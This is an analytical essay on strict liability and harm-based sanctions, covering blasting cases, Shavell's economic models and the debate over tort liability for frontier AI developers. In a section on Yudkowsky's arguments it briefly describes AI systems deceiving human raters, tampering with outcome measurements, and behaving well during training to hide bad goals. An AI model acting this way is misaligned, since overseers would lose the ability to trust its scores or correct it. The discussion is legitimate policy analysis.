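# Strict liability and outcome-based sanctions: can penalties be anchored in real harm?

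## What does it mean to tie a sanction to harm?

A harm-based sanction is a penalty that someone pays because harm has occurred, and in proportion to that harm. Most examples come from tort law, which determines when an accident victim can recover losses from the person who caused the accident, though fines can work the same way. Legal scholars, among them Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner, began to analyse accident law as a system of incentives around 1970, and economists have since developed most of the theory. They want to know whether people cause less harm when they must pay for it. The question has recently come up for companies that build advanced AI and, in a different form, for the training of AI systems.

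### One accident under three rules

On 10 June 1895, nineteen-year-old Annie Harten was travelling on a public highway near Irvington, New York, when a section of a tree fell on her, killing her. Men working on private land had dynamited the tree. A casebook edition, H2O's *Sullivan v. Dunham*, says the section flew more than four hundred feet. No law forbade the use of dynamite, and nobody showed that the blasters had been careless or unskilled. Harten's estate sued, and the case reached the state's highest court as the New York Court of Appeals' *Sullivan v. Dunham* (1900).

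If the law imposed no liability for such accidents, Harten's family would bear the whole loss, and the blasters would have no financial reason to use a smaller charge or post a lookout on the road.

Under negligence, whoever causes a harm pays only if they took less than reasonable care. A court must then decide what a reasonable blaster would have done and find out what these blasters did. The usual economic reading of "reasonable" comes from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, under which a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is smaller than the probability of the accident (P) times the loss (L). A Harvard teaching essay, *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, illustrates this with a chimney whose sparks have a 1 percent chance of causing $10,000 of damage to a neighbour's roof. The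 expected loss is $100, so the owner is negligent for going without a spark-catcher if it costs $80, but not if it costs $200. Harten's estate had no evidence of any omitted precaution, so it would have recovered nothing under negligence.

Strict liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, however careful they were. The New York Court of Appeals in substance applied this rule, though it spoke of trespass and "absolute liability". It held the blasters liable "regardless of the care they may have used", reasoning that the accident was a misfortune for them but a greater one for the woman who died. A court applying this rule has much less to find out, because it needs "only to observe the harm", as the legal economist Shavell writes in *Liability for Accidents* (2005).

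Strict liability allows an activity to continue if those responsible pay for the harm it causes, and it requires no finding of wrongdoing. New York's judges made this explicit when they extended the rule. The 1900 decision covered damage from debris, but victims still had to prove negligence for damage from concussion, the shock that a blast sends through air and ground. The New York Court of Appeals ended that distinction in *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969). Tunnel builders had set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from a Brooklyn garage, and the owners of the garage and of a car inside it did not try to prove carelessness. Chief Judge Fuld wrote that the issue was whether the blaster or the innocent neighbour should bear the cost of the damage, not whether blasting was lawful.

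Negligence is still the ordinary rule. According to Shavell (2018), American courts impose strict liability only on activities that are uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell considers the requirement that the activity be uncommon a serious mistake, because it exempts every dangerous activity that is widespread.

### Paying for harm, for conduct and for results

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) sorts legal interventions by their timing. A regulator can prevent an act, by refusing a nuclear plant its licence or fencing off a reservoir. It can penalise the act whether or not harm follows, as when it fines a hotel that has no sprinklers but has never had a fire. Or it can impose a sanction only after harm occurs.

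A fine like the hotel's is a conduct-based sanction. It depends on an evaluator, meaning the person, court, agency or model whose judgment decides a reward or penalty. Safety inspections, licensing decisions and ratings work the same way. The evaluator looks at what someone did, or proposes to do, and estimates how dangerous or good it is.

The argument for waiting until harm occurs before imposing a sanction is that the state may estimate the risk poorly. In Shavell's example, someone leaves a live wire exposed. If the state does not know how likely anyone is to step on the wire, it cannot set the right fine for leaving it there, but it can charge for an injury if one happens, because harm is evidence of dangerousness. Acting before harm occurs is better when the state knows more than the party does. If officials know that an insecticide causes cancer and its users do not, the threat of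 later liability will do little to change what the users spray, so officials do better to warn them or ban the insecticide.

Real rules often tie sanctions to both harm and conduct. Negligence liability requires harm and careless conduct, so a blaster pays nothing if he was careless but his debris landed in an empty field, or if he was careful but his debris killed someone. Criminal law punishes attempted murder, but it punishes murder more severely.

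An outcome-based contract applies the same idea to pay. Governments that buy public services have traditionally paid for inputs or activities, such as staff or sessions delivered. Under the model described in the Government Outcomes Lab's *Outcomes-based contracting*, payment depends on changes in the lives of the people who use the service. In one version, the social impact bond, an outside investor finances the service and is repaid with a premium only if the specified outcomes occur. In its definition, the Oxford report *Beyond impact bonds* also requires the outcomes to be "pre-defined". A court can assess the damage to a wrecked garage afterwards, but the parties to an outcome contract have to decide in advance which results will count, and any result they leave out, good or bad, does not affect payment.

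### Why reality is good at correcting beliefs

This matters for AI because of an argument that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made in 2022. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* lists his reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. Point 21 begins with the observation that "when you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Training adjusts a system a little after each error, and since there is roughly one right answer about what the world is like, the adjustments push the system towards it. Goals, he argues, have no single right answer, because many different sets of goals are consistent enough that an agent would keep them on reflection. If a system's goal produces good results in every case its developers test and terrible ones elsewhere, the tests will not correct it. His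 main precedent is human evolution, where natural selection rewarded only reproduction but produced a species that flies to the Moon and no longer pursues reproduction very faithfully.

The Irvington blasters illustrate the contrast. If they believed that a charge of that size would throw wood two hundred feet at most, the explosion proved them wrong within seconds by throwing it farther. But it could not show that they were wrong to be indifferent to people on the road, if that was their attitude.

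Several properties make the physical world such a good corrector of beliefs:

- It is automatic. Nobody has to file a complaint for the tree to come down.
- It is hard to deceive. The blasters could have persuaded an inspector that the charge was safe, but their confidence had no effect on the range of the debris.
- It applies in every case where the belief bears on what happens, without sampling or selective enforcement.
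- It is often quick, and then the person who made the error can connect it with the result. (Often, but not always: a worker's mistaken belief that a dust is harmless may survive for decades.)

Values are corrected mostly by other people's judgments, and for AI systems much of that correction comes from human raters who score their outputs. The MIRI list sharply criticises this method too, because raters make systematic errors, and a system that learns to maximise their ratings learns to produce outputs they misjudge. A sufficiently capable system could also raise its score by deceiving them.

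If human judgments of conduct correct values only weakly, sanctions tied to real harm might correct them better, because whether harm occurs does not depend on what an evaluator thinks. A similar idea already has advocates in law. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that courts should hold frontier AI developers strictly liable, as they do people who blast with dynamite. Yudkowsky's list contains at least two objections to the general proposal, which is not his. One is that an AI system only ever receives a measurement of the outcome, and it can tamper with that measurement as it can with a human rating. Another is that nobody can learn from a failure that kills everyone.

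### The chain from harm to sanction

A more ordinary problem with every sanction of this type, including those unrelated to AI, is that harm does not automatically lead to a penalty. Someone has to notice the harm, trace it to a cause and claim for it. A court or agency then has to put a value on it, the responsible party has to pay, and whoever made the dangerous decision has to feel the payment. The losses from each step multiply together. If each of these six steps passed on four-fifths of the harm, the decision-maker would feel about 26 percent of it.

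*Noticing* a harm is often difficult. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, suspected that more depends on this step than on any later one. They describe shipyard workers who assumed that ten years of installing insulation would leave them short of breath. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when the workers stopped regarding their breathlessness as normal. People living downwind of a nuclear test site may likewise have cancer without knowing it, and those responsible for the radiation may have reasons to keep them from finding out.

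*Tracing* was easy in Harten's case because a piece of the defendants' tree killed her. It was harder in the case of the Brooklyn garage, where the defendants' expert blamed the cracked walls on poor maintenance and deterioration. The court ruled that the owners didn't have to prove negligence, but it sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the blast had caused the damage. Strict liability removes the dispute about care, but a human evaluator still has to settle the dispute about cause.

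When a sanction depends on injured people filing claims, it can be poorly matched to negligent harm. *Relation between malpractice claims and adverse events due to negligence* (Localio, Lawthers, Brennan et al., 1991) matched the records of more than 30,000 patients hospitalised in New York in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients injured by medical negligence, 8 filed a claim, or about 1.5 percent after weighting. Most of the claims in the sample concerned events that the reviewers did not consider negligent injuries. The injured patients would have had to prove fault, so strict liability might have encouraged more of them to claim, though not those who never knew that an error had hurt them.

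A later survey covered injuries and illnesses of all kinds. According to Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, James Anderson and colleagues at RAND followed roughly 3,000 Americans who had suffered a significant injury or illness in 2017. About 26 percent blamed someone else, 7 percent sought compensation and around 2 percent sued. Much illness is nobody's fault, so not every case without a lawsuit is a failure of the system. Among those who blamed another party for an extremely serious condition, 93 percent sought compensation, which suggests that people who blame someone are much more likely to seek compensation for the gravest harms.

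When some victims don't bring claims, the injurer's incentives change. In the Harvard essay's example, a factory does $10 of damage to each of 100 people downstream, and a $750 filter would prevent it. The filter is worth buying because the total harm is $1,000. But if only 60 of the victims can afford to sue, the factory expects to pay $600, so polluting is cheaper than buying the filter.

When a court or agency *values* the harm, it arrives at a figure that may be called adjudicated harm, which can differ from the harm that occurred. In the Brooklyn case, the trial court put the damage at about $4,400 for the garage owner and $329 for the car owner. Repair costs can anchor such figures, but there is no similar reference point for the life of a nineteen-year-old, whom no payment can make whole.

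A sanction tied to harm deters poorly when the party has too little money to pay it. Shavell gives the example of an act that brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. The expected harm is 100, so the act is not worth the risk. Liability for the harm deters only people with assets of at least 500, because a 10 percent chance of losing 500 cancels the gain of 50. A fine that is certain to follow the act, whether or not harm occurs, deters anyone who has 50 to lose. Limited assets therefore weaken harm-based sanctions more than conduct-based ones, and the gap widens as the harm becomes rarer and larger.

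Even full payment for a harm may come from someone other than the person who caused it. *Police Indemnification* (Schwartz, 2014) uses records from 44 of the largest American law enforcement agencies and 37 smaller ones to show that governments paid about 99.98 percent of the money plaintiffs recovered in civil rights suits against the police. Officers almost never contributed, even when their employers had dismissed them or prosecutors had charged them over the same conduct. A city that pays may respond by training or supervising its officers differently, but the officer who used force bears the sanction only if the employer finds a way to pass it on.

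### Changing conduct and changing wants

Suppose liability works as intended, and a blaster who once lost a lawsuit now waits until the road is empty. He may have come to care about travellers, or he may only want to avoid another judgment. Economic models of liability assume the second motive, treating the party's wants as fixed while the sanction changes the consequences of acting on them. That assumption is usually enough for accident law, because travellers are equally safe either way. But the motive matters when the blaster works somewhere remote and expects nobody to trace the damage to him, because he then has no reason to wait if he only wants to avoid a judgment.

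Much of the worry about AI systems is that they could behave well without having good goals. Yudkowsky wrote that developers can score a system's outward behaviour but have no general method for giving it a particular goal or checking that the goal is there, and that a system with bad goals might behave well in order to pass. Training alters the system itself and can change what it pursues, though not necessarily in the direction the developers intended. A damages award against a developer acts on the company's costs, and it affects the system's goals only if the company responds by training the system differently and the training works.

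## How does strict liability reach precautions that no court can see?

Liability changes what a decision costs the party who makes it. The economic theory of accidents counts both the expense of precaution and the harm that precaution fails to prevent. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, asked whether each rule leads people to weigh the two correctly. If only the injurer's behaviour affects the risk, strict liability does better, because courts that judge an injurer's care under negligence don't consider all of that behaviour.

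### Two routes to the same amount of care

Let x be what an injurer spends on precaution, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h the harm an accident does. More spending lowers the probability, but each further dollar buys less safety than the one before. In the simplest version of the model, which Shavell sets out in the 2005 survey, society wants the smallest possible total of

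x + p(x)h

The spending that achieves this is x*, the level at which one more dollar of precaution would prevent exactly one dollar of expected harm. An injurer who spends less skips precautions that are worth more than they cost, and one who spends more wastes money.

Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the precaution and also pays h whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost is x + p(x)h, the sum that society wants to minimise, so an injurer who cares only about money chooses x* even if the court doesn't know what x* is.

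Negligence can produce the same spending if the court sets its standard of reasonable care at x*. An injurer that meets the standard pays nothing after an accident, so its total cost is x*, and spending more would gain it nothing. If it spends less, it becomes liable and its expected cost is x + p(x)h. This is at least x* + p(x*)h, the minimum, and therefore more than x*. The injurer therefore meets the standard exactly. Shavell credits this result to a 1973 paper by Brown.

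Strict liability and negligence still differ in who bears the losses from accidents that reasonable care does not prevent, since negligence leaves those losses with the victims. In the model, everybody meets the standard of care, so no court finds anyone negligent. Real courts find negligence often enough to show that the model's assumptions are optimistic.

The most generous assumption is that the court knows everything relevant about care, including how much spending on it reduces the risk. In practice, care involves many precautions, and some leave no trace. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. A court can't include these glances in its standard of care if it can't observe them, so negligence gives the driver no financial reason to look. Under strict liability, the driver pays the same damages for a collision that a glance would have prevented, whether or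 not anyone can prove that he failed to look.

### A haulage firm with tired drivers

In a hypothetical example, each trip by a haulage firm carries a 2 percent risk of an accident that would do $100,000 of harm. A brake check costs $300, and giving the driver proper rest costs $200. Each precaution cuts the risk by half a percentage point, whether or not the firm takes the other, so both together cut it to 1 percent. The brake check produces a signed record, but the rest leaves nothing that a court could examine afterwards.

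Reducing the risk by half a percentage point prevents $500 in expected harm, so both precautions are worth taking. A trip with neither costs society $2,000 in expected harm. A trip with both costs $1,500, of which $500 is for the precautions and $1,000 is the remaining expected harm.

Under negligence, the firm checks the brakes because the court will ask about them. It skips the rest, which would cost $200 and save it nothing, since a firm with a clean brake record isn't liable. The brake check costs the firm $300 per trip, and it runs any trip worth more than that after fuel and wages. But each of these trips costs society $1,800, counting the brake check and $1,500 of expected harm to other people.

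Under strict liability, the firm itself bears the $1,500 of expected harm. Letting its drivers sleep costs $200 and now saves the firm $500, so it lets them sleep. It checks the brakes for the same reason. Its cost per trip is $1,500, and it turns down any trip worth less than that.

Suppose five customers offer the firm trips worth $400, $900, $1,400, $1,600 and $2,500. The table adds an intermediate case, in which the court applies a negligence rule but can somehow tell whether drivers rested.

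| Rule | Firm's cost per trip | Society's cost per trip | Trips the firm makes | Value of the trips minus their cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, rest hidden | $300 | $1,800 | all five | −$2,200 |
| Negligence, rest visible | $500 | $1,500 | four | $400 |
| Strict liability | $1,500 | $1,500 | two | $1,100 |

Making rest visible removes most of the loss in this example, though with other numbers it might not. Some loss remains. The firm still makes the trips worth $900 and $1,400, because it pays for its precautions while strangers bear the remaining $1,000 of expected harm.

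Economists call the number of trips the activity level, meaning how much of a risky activity a party engages in, as distinct from how carefully. If b(z) is the benefit of making z trips, society wants the largest value of

b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

and the firm should keep adding trips until the last one is worth just x* + p(x*)h. Under strict liability it does so. Under negligence it carries on until the last trip is worth only x*. The gap between the two stopping points is p(x*)h, the expected harm that remains after reasonable care. If that remainder is tiny, negligence does almost as well as strict liability. For an activity like blasting, which stays dangerous in careful hands, the gap is large.

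The example assumes that the firm calculates perfectly, and we would need evidence to know whether real firms respond this way. The model also assumes that the injurer knows p(x). Strict liability gives a firm a reason to take precautions that courts can't see, but the firm still has to know or find out which ones work.

### How the cost reaches customers

In a competitive market, the number of trips depends on buyers as well as on the firm. In Shavell's example, if careful taxi drivers owe nothing to the pedestrians they hit, fares cover only the cost of running the taxi, and these low fares lead to extra rides and extra accidents. Strict liability raises fares by the expected loss to pedestrians. Passengers who value a ride at less than the higher fare then walk or stay at home, so no official has to decide how many taxi rides a city should have.

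The argument changes when the victims are the customers, as when a restaurant poisons its diners. Under negligence, the price of a meal leaves out the risk that remains even in a clean kitchen. Diners bear that risk, so they eat out the right amount if they estimate it correctly and too often if they underestimate it. Strict liability makes their estimate irrelevant, because the price already includes the expected loss and the restaurant will compensate anyone who falls ill. Shavell notes an exception for fatal poisoning. Because no payment can compensate the dead, diners who underestimate that risk still take more of it than they would want to.

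A legislature that prefers negligence could try to correct the activity level by taxing the activity. If rest were visible, a tax of $1,000 per trip would bring the haulage firm's cost up to the right $1,500, though someone would have to count the trips and know the remaining risk. Courts could also demand more care than x*. Shavell shows that under plausible assumptions the best negligence standard is stricter than the care that would be ideal by itself, because expensive precautions discourage some of the excess activity. For example, a court might insist on a $600 brake inspection that is hardly safer than the $300 one. The firm would then drop the trip worth $400, but it would also waste $300 on every trip that was worth making.

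### Victims who could have been careful

Pedestrians can also make the road safer by looking before they cross, though the analysis so far has considered only the firm's precautions. In the model, pedestrians take no care under strict liability because the firm compensates them for every loss. This is implausible for injuries, since money doesn't undo a crushed leg and nobody steps in front of a lorry because the haulier is insured. The prediction is more believable for property. A shopkeeper beside a blasting site who expects full payment for any broken windows has little reason to board them up before a blast.

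The usual answer is a defence of contributory negligence, under which the injurer escapes paying if the victim took less than reasonable care. Victims then take care to keep their claims, and injurers who expect careful victims still choose x*. But the court now has to decide what a careful pedestrian would have done and what this one did, the kind of inquiry strict liability was supposed to avoid. Shavell accepts that the defence weakens the rule's informational advantage. The court also can't check whether the pedestrian glanced left, just as, under negligence, it couldn't check whether the driver had rested.

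It is even harder for liability to correct how far people walk. A haulier makes the right number of trips only if it bears the whole expected loss from each, but pedestrians walk the right distance only if they bear the whole loss themselves. Shavell gives a short proof that these conditions conflict. Let l be the expected loss for each unit of driving and walking, and q the expected payment from injurer to victim. Correct driving requires q = l and correct walking requires q = 0, so a payment can satisfy both only if the expected loss is zero. The proof covers every liability rule that depends on the harm and on the two parties' care.

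One solution is for injurers to pay the state instead of their victims. Shavell observes that if hauliers paid the state for the harm they caused and pedestrians bore their own losses, both groups would choose the right care and the right amount of activity. Most people would find this very pure form of harm-based sanction unjust. It would also remove victims' main reason to report accidents, and harm-based sanctions usually depend on those reports.

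If the law keeps compensation, it has to choose whose activity to control. Shavell uses this choice to explain why courts apply strict liability to explosives and wild animals. Keeping a tiger is a distinctive activity that endangers people who are doing nothing unusual. Annie Harten was walking along a public highway, and a rule that made people walk less would have achieved little.

Victims of cyberattacks are in a different position because their own defences do much to prevent harm. The economist Joshua Gans has modelled AI providers whose services help attackers, defenders and ordinary productive users. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), compensating the target weakens its defence and raises the attackers' profits. Compensation can likewise make pedestrians less careful, but in a cyberattack a third party also profits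 from the carelessness. Gans finds that if access to cybersecurity services is fixed, it can be best for a monopoly provider to bear part of the loss, but never all of it so long as the service is worth providing.

### When the damages are wrong

All these results assume that courts award damages equal to the harm. Strict liability depends on this assumption more than negligence does, which is easy to miss when comparing only what each rule requires courts to know about care.

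If courts award only half the harm in the haulage example, taking half a percentage point off the risk saves the firm only $250 under strict liability. The firm therefore still pays $200 to rest its drivers, but not $300 to check the brakes. It also runs every trip worth more than $950, although each costs society $1,700.

Under negligence the same error changes nothing. A firm that skips the brake check becomes liable for the entire accident, not just for the extra risk it has created. Even at half damages, its cheapest way of operating without the check would cost it $950 a trip. The check costs $300, so the firm does it. It would stop checking only if it expected to pay less than 15 percent of the harm. Its drivers stay tired whatever the damages are.

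The difference is larger if losses along the chain from harm to sanction mean that the firm bears only 26 percent of the harm. Under strict liability, each precaution would then save the firm about $131, and it would take neither. Under negligence, it would still check the brakes, provided that a court hearing the case could detect a missing check. Strict liability would still reduce the number of trips somewhat, because the firm would run only those worth more than about $524.

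Awards that are too high also cause problems under strict liability. If courts awarded double the harm, the strictly liable firm would expect to pay $2,500 a trip and would refuse work worth $2,000, even though that work would benefit society. Damages act as a price under strict liability, so a wrong award distorts every decision that depends on it. The firm under negligence would carry on as before, because damages there act as a threat and need only be large enough to make it take due care.

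### What counts as care

Shavell argues at the end of the 1980 article that the activity level differs from care only in that courts leave it out of the standard of reasonable care. If they included it, a firm would have to choose the right number of trips to escape liability. This would eliminate excess trips by firms already in the market, though too many new firms might still enter.

Courts usually don't consider how much of an activity people engage in because they would struggle to judge it. They would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and they might not even be able to find out how many miles the person had driven. They do sometimes consider an activity when it is easy to judge. Shavell points to the doctrine of "coming to the nuisance", which counts against someone who moves in next to an existing source of noise or smoke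 and then complains. Moving there is an activity, and courts consider it because they can easily see that it was a bad idea.

The same reasoning applies to anything else the standard omits. Shavell gives the example of research, which he takes from Posner. If courts ask whether a firm used the available safety technology but not whether it did enough to develop better technology, firms that face only negligence liability will do too little research.

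New kinds of records can let courts see precautions they couldn't see before. Many countries require lorries to carry devices that record driving hours, and a court with such a record can treat a missed rest period as negligence. The court still can't tell whether the driver slept during the rest periods he took.

### Is releasing a dangerous model a lack of care?

Two American law professors disagree about where this boundary lies for frontier AI. They had already disagreed about the role of tort law in 2024. Ketan Ramakrishnan and two co-authors argued that it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrived, and Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should do far more.

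Weil discusses activity levels in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a manuscript of July 2026 that Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. As Ramakrishnan presents the argument, a negligence court asks which further precaution the defendant should have taken. Weil argues that some failures of advanced models come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent", so the court has no such precaution to name. A developer that took every known precaution would then owe nothing, even if building the model was highly dangerous in the first place. Weil concludes that negligence "has no purchase" in these cases and that strict liability should apply.

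Several other proposals start from the risk that remains after reasonable care. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* compares advanced AI with blasting and handling nuclear waste, which stay hazardous even with every precaution. In Shavell's terms, it claims that p(x*)h, the expected harm that remains, is large. If so, the activity level matters a great deal. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would declare developing, training and releasing a frontier model abnormally dangerous, and would bar developers from arguing in their defense that the model acted unexpectedly.

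Ramakrishnan replies that Weil has misdescribed negligence. Releasing a model despite a substantial remaining risk can be called too much activity or a lack of care in the business of releasing models, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. He also doesn't think the label decides the case. Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where they can't play it without substantial risk.

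Ramakrishnan concedes that judges sometimes refuse to examine such choices. Few would let a jury find a truck driver negligent for taking a longer, prettier road to the shops, even though the detour puts more pedestrians at risk. But he attributes this largely to social norms, which are less tolerant of releasing a system that might do serious harm in ways its maker can't foresee than of ordinary driving. Jurors hear a broad instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do, which doesn't mention activity levels. He thinks a developer who told them that nobody could have prevented the model's behaviour would be inviting punitive damages, which are awarded beyond the victim's loss to punish or deter. He found no AI developer that had tried this defence. In the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, OpenAI said in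 its answer that it had tested the model thoroughly and built in safeguards.

Ramakrishnan seems to be right about what courts are *allowed* to do. Refusing to release a model is a precaution, and there is no reason in Shavell's account why a court couldn't treat it as one. The absence of the "unpreventable" defence from a handful of early cases is weaker evidence, because those cases concern chatbots and suicide, where developers can point to safeguards. *Bolton v. Stone* is also less encouraging than the quotation suggests. The cricket club won because balls left the ground so rarely that the Lords thought it reasonable to go on playing.

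But the economic case for strict liability holds even if courts have the power to examine activity, as long as they examine it badly. To control the haulage firm's trips through negligence, a court would have to condemn the trip worth $1,400 and permit the one worth $1,600, and only the firm knows which is which. For an AI release, the court would have to compare a risk that nobody has measured well with benefits that the developer has a strong incentive to exaggerate. It could probably catch a reckless release, but in a closer case it would be guessing. If it approved the release, the developer would owe nothing for the harm that followed. Much of what determines the risk may also never come up at trial, such as how many copies of an unreleased model a company runs internally, or whether it delays a training run by a month to investigate something odd.

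The case that Weil stresses is also difficult for strict liability. Shavell's injurer chooses x* because it knows how each precaution affects the risk. If science can't predict or prevent a failure, a developer can't take the precaution that would have stopped it, however large the damages it would owe. Strict liability can still make the developer hesitate before it builds or releases the model. It can also reward safety research, because a developer that discovers a working precaution keeps the savings, even if no court would have thought to require it. A LawAI commentary describes the hope that, under the proposal, laboratories will ask what would make their systems safe instead of which requirements they must meet to satisfy a regulator.

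Ramakrishnan has other reasons to prefer negligence, including that developers can't charge for some of the benefits to the public and that strict liability is weak against a company that a disaster would bankrupt anyway. On activity levels alone, the two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Both want the developer to pay when it should never have released the model, but they disagree about whether a court must first decide that the release was wrong.

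## Is a court's finding of harm closer to reality than a judgment of conduct?

Under strict liability, a court still has to decide whether harm occurred, what to compare the victim's position with, whether the law counts the difference as harm, and how much money that difference is worth. People make all of these decisions and can get any of them wrong. So the argument for harm-based sanctions depends on findings of harm being more accurate than findings about conduct, or at least wrong in ways that distort incentives less.

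### Did harm occur?

Medical malpractice offers a rare chance to compare findings of harm with judgments of conduct. In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006) asked trained physicians to review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The physicians judged whether the patient had been injured and, if so, whether medical error had caused the injury. A second physician, unaware of the first one's answers, reviewed a tenth of the files. On a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.78 on injury and 0.63 on error. For missed or late diagnoses, agreement on error was only 0.42.

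This is roughly what a supporter of strict liability would hope to see, but it is weak support. The margins of error overlap, and the question about error covered both whether the doctor had made a mistake and whether the mistake had caused the injury. Strict liability removes only the need to decide whether the doctor made a mistake.

Payment matched the physicians' view in 73 percent of claims. In 16 percent the patient received nothing despite an injury caused by error, and in 10 percent the insurer paid although the physicians found no error. Only six claims led to payment without any documented injury. Most of these outcomes were settlements. Among the 208 claims that involved an injury and went to a verdict, the verdict agreed with the physicians about 70 percent of the time. The physicians could see how each claim had ended, which may have biased their judgments towards the result,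 so the true rate of agreement may be lower. The sample includes only people who filed claims, and most negligently injured patients never do.

Courts have done worse when the science was unsettled. In the late 1970s, parents began to sue the manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, over their children's birth defects. The manufacturer stopped selling it in 1983, blaming the cost of the litigation. In 1987 a jury in Washington awarded one family $95 million, but judges later threw out the award. Another Bendectin case reached the US Supreme Court in 1993. In that case, the company's expert cited more than thirty published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused birth defects. American regulators approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

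Litigation over silicone breast implants followed a similar course. In 1991 a jury awarded $7.3 million to a woman who blamed her implants for her connective tissue disease. Manufacturers agreed to a settlement of more than $4 billion in 1994, and one of them, Dow Corning, filed for bankruptcy the next year. In 1999 a committee of the US Institute of Medicine found no convincing evidence that implants caused such diseases, though it confirmed that implants often ruptured or hardened. Many claimants had therefore suffered a real harm, but much of the money was for diseases that had not been shown to come from implants. Removing the question of whether the defendant took enough care would not have prevented either mistake, because both were about what caused the harm.

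### Which losses count, and against what baseline?

Economists define harm as a fall in the victim's well-being or profit, and full compensation as the sum that reverses it. *Tort Damages* (Visscher, 2008) derives several rules from these definitions. Someone whose car is in the repair shop should recover the cost of a rental car but not of its fuel, since they would have bought fuel anyway. The court should deduct any benefit the accident brought the victim. If the victim was unusually fragile, the injurer should pay for the unusually large loss. Each rule depends on an account of what would have happened without the accident, which nobody can observe.

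The baseline can also change whether a sanction induces care. A court can compare the victim's position with one in which no accident happened, or with one in which the injurer took due care and some risk remained. Under the first baseline, negligence kept the haulage firm checking its brakes despite low awards, because skipping the check would have made it liable for whole accidents. Under the second, a firm that skips the $300 check is liable only for the $500 of expected harm that this adds to a trip. If awards are half the true harm, the firm pays an average of $250 a trip, which is less than the check costs, so it skips the check. Visscher credits the underlying point to Kahan, who showed that with this baseline negligence needs full damages as much as strict liability does.

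Some losses are never valued because the law excludes them. In January 1959, a ship broke loose on the Buffalo River and hit another, and both jammed against a bridge. Ice piled up behind them and the river flooded the land upstream. The courts let owners of flooded property recover, but not Cargill, a grain company that had to buy replacement wheat because its own was stuck on a ship below the blockage. Courts often deny compensation for purely economic losses like Cargill's, which don't result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. There is a decent economic argument for this restriction. When a closed road sends one café's customers to another nearby, the first owner's loss is largely the second's gain, so charging the injurer for all the lost sales would overstate the harm. But the extra transport and storage that Cargill paid for used up real resources.

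Harm that is spread thinly can escape liability even if the law recognises it. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Litigation and the Legal Process*, gives an example in which an accident costs its victim $1,000, and the injurer could cut its probability from 10 percent to 1 percent by spending $10. A lawsuit would cost the victim $3,000, so nobody sues and the injurer doesn't spend the $10. If victims did sue, total expected costs would fall from $100 to $70, even with $5,000 of legal costs for each accident that still happened. Class actions, in which many victims share one lawsuit, recover some of these losses.

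Other victims, such as the dead, cannot sue at all. Under the old common law nobody could claim for a death, and legislatures began to change this only in the 1840s. Many American statutes then based damages on what survivors had lost, chiefly money and services, so killing a retired person with no dependants could cost less than breaking a young worker's leg. People not yet born and wild animals cannot sue either, though some environmental statutes let governments claim for damaged rivers and wildlife.

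### What is the harm worth?

A court can value the damage to a dented car at what a competent mechanic would charge to repair it, even if the owner plans to fix it himself or leave the dent. Visscher notes that this standardised method costs little to apply and is usually good enough. It doesn't work for pain, grief and disfigurement, which have no repair bill.

The best evidence on how people turn such judgments into money comes from research on punitive damages. In *Assessing Punitive Damages*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade (1997) recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county and gave each ten short cases about injuries from products. In every case the victim had already received $200,000 in compensation. One group rated from 0 to 6 how outrageous the company's behaviour was, and a second rated on the same scale how severely it deserved punishment. A third group set punitive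 damages in dollars.

Groups that differed in sex, race, income and age ranked the cases almost identically by deserved punishment, with a median correlation of 0.99. The researchers then drew answers at random to form two sets of artificial twelve-person juries and compared their judgments of the same cases. The two sets correlated at 0.89 on the punishment scale but only at 0.42 in dollars. In one case against a large company, the median award was $2 million, and 95 percent of awards fell between $500,000 and $15 million. The researchers suggest that jurors share a sense of how bad the conduct was but have no common unit for expressing it in money, like people asked to rate the loudness of a noise without being told what counts as a ten.

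These juries did not deliberate, but *Punitive Damages*, a later book based on more than 600 mock juries, reports that discussion did not moderate the awards either. It also describes two identical Alabama lawsuits against BMW, in the same court and before the same judge, in which one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other nothing. Exxon paid for the 1997 study while appealing against a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Other researchers found real punitive awards fairly predictable on a logarithmic scale, where $1 million is as far from $2 million as $10 million is from $20 million. Sunstein and colleagues accept this but reply that defendants pay in ordinary dollars.

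Punitive damages don't measure the victim's loss, so the study applies to compensation only by analogy. The analogy seems fair for pain and suffering, where jurors also have to pick a number from an open-ended scale, but poor for repair bills. Even so, the result is awkward for strict liability, which drops a question about conduct that ordinary people largely agreed on and keeps the question of money, on which they didn't.

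### Judging a decision by how it turned out

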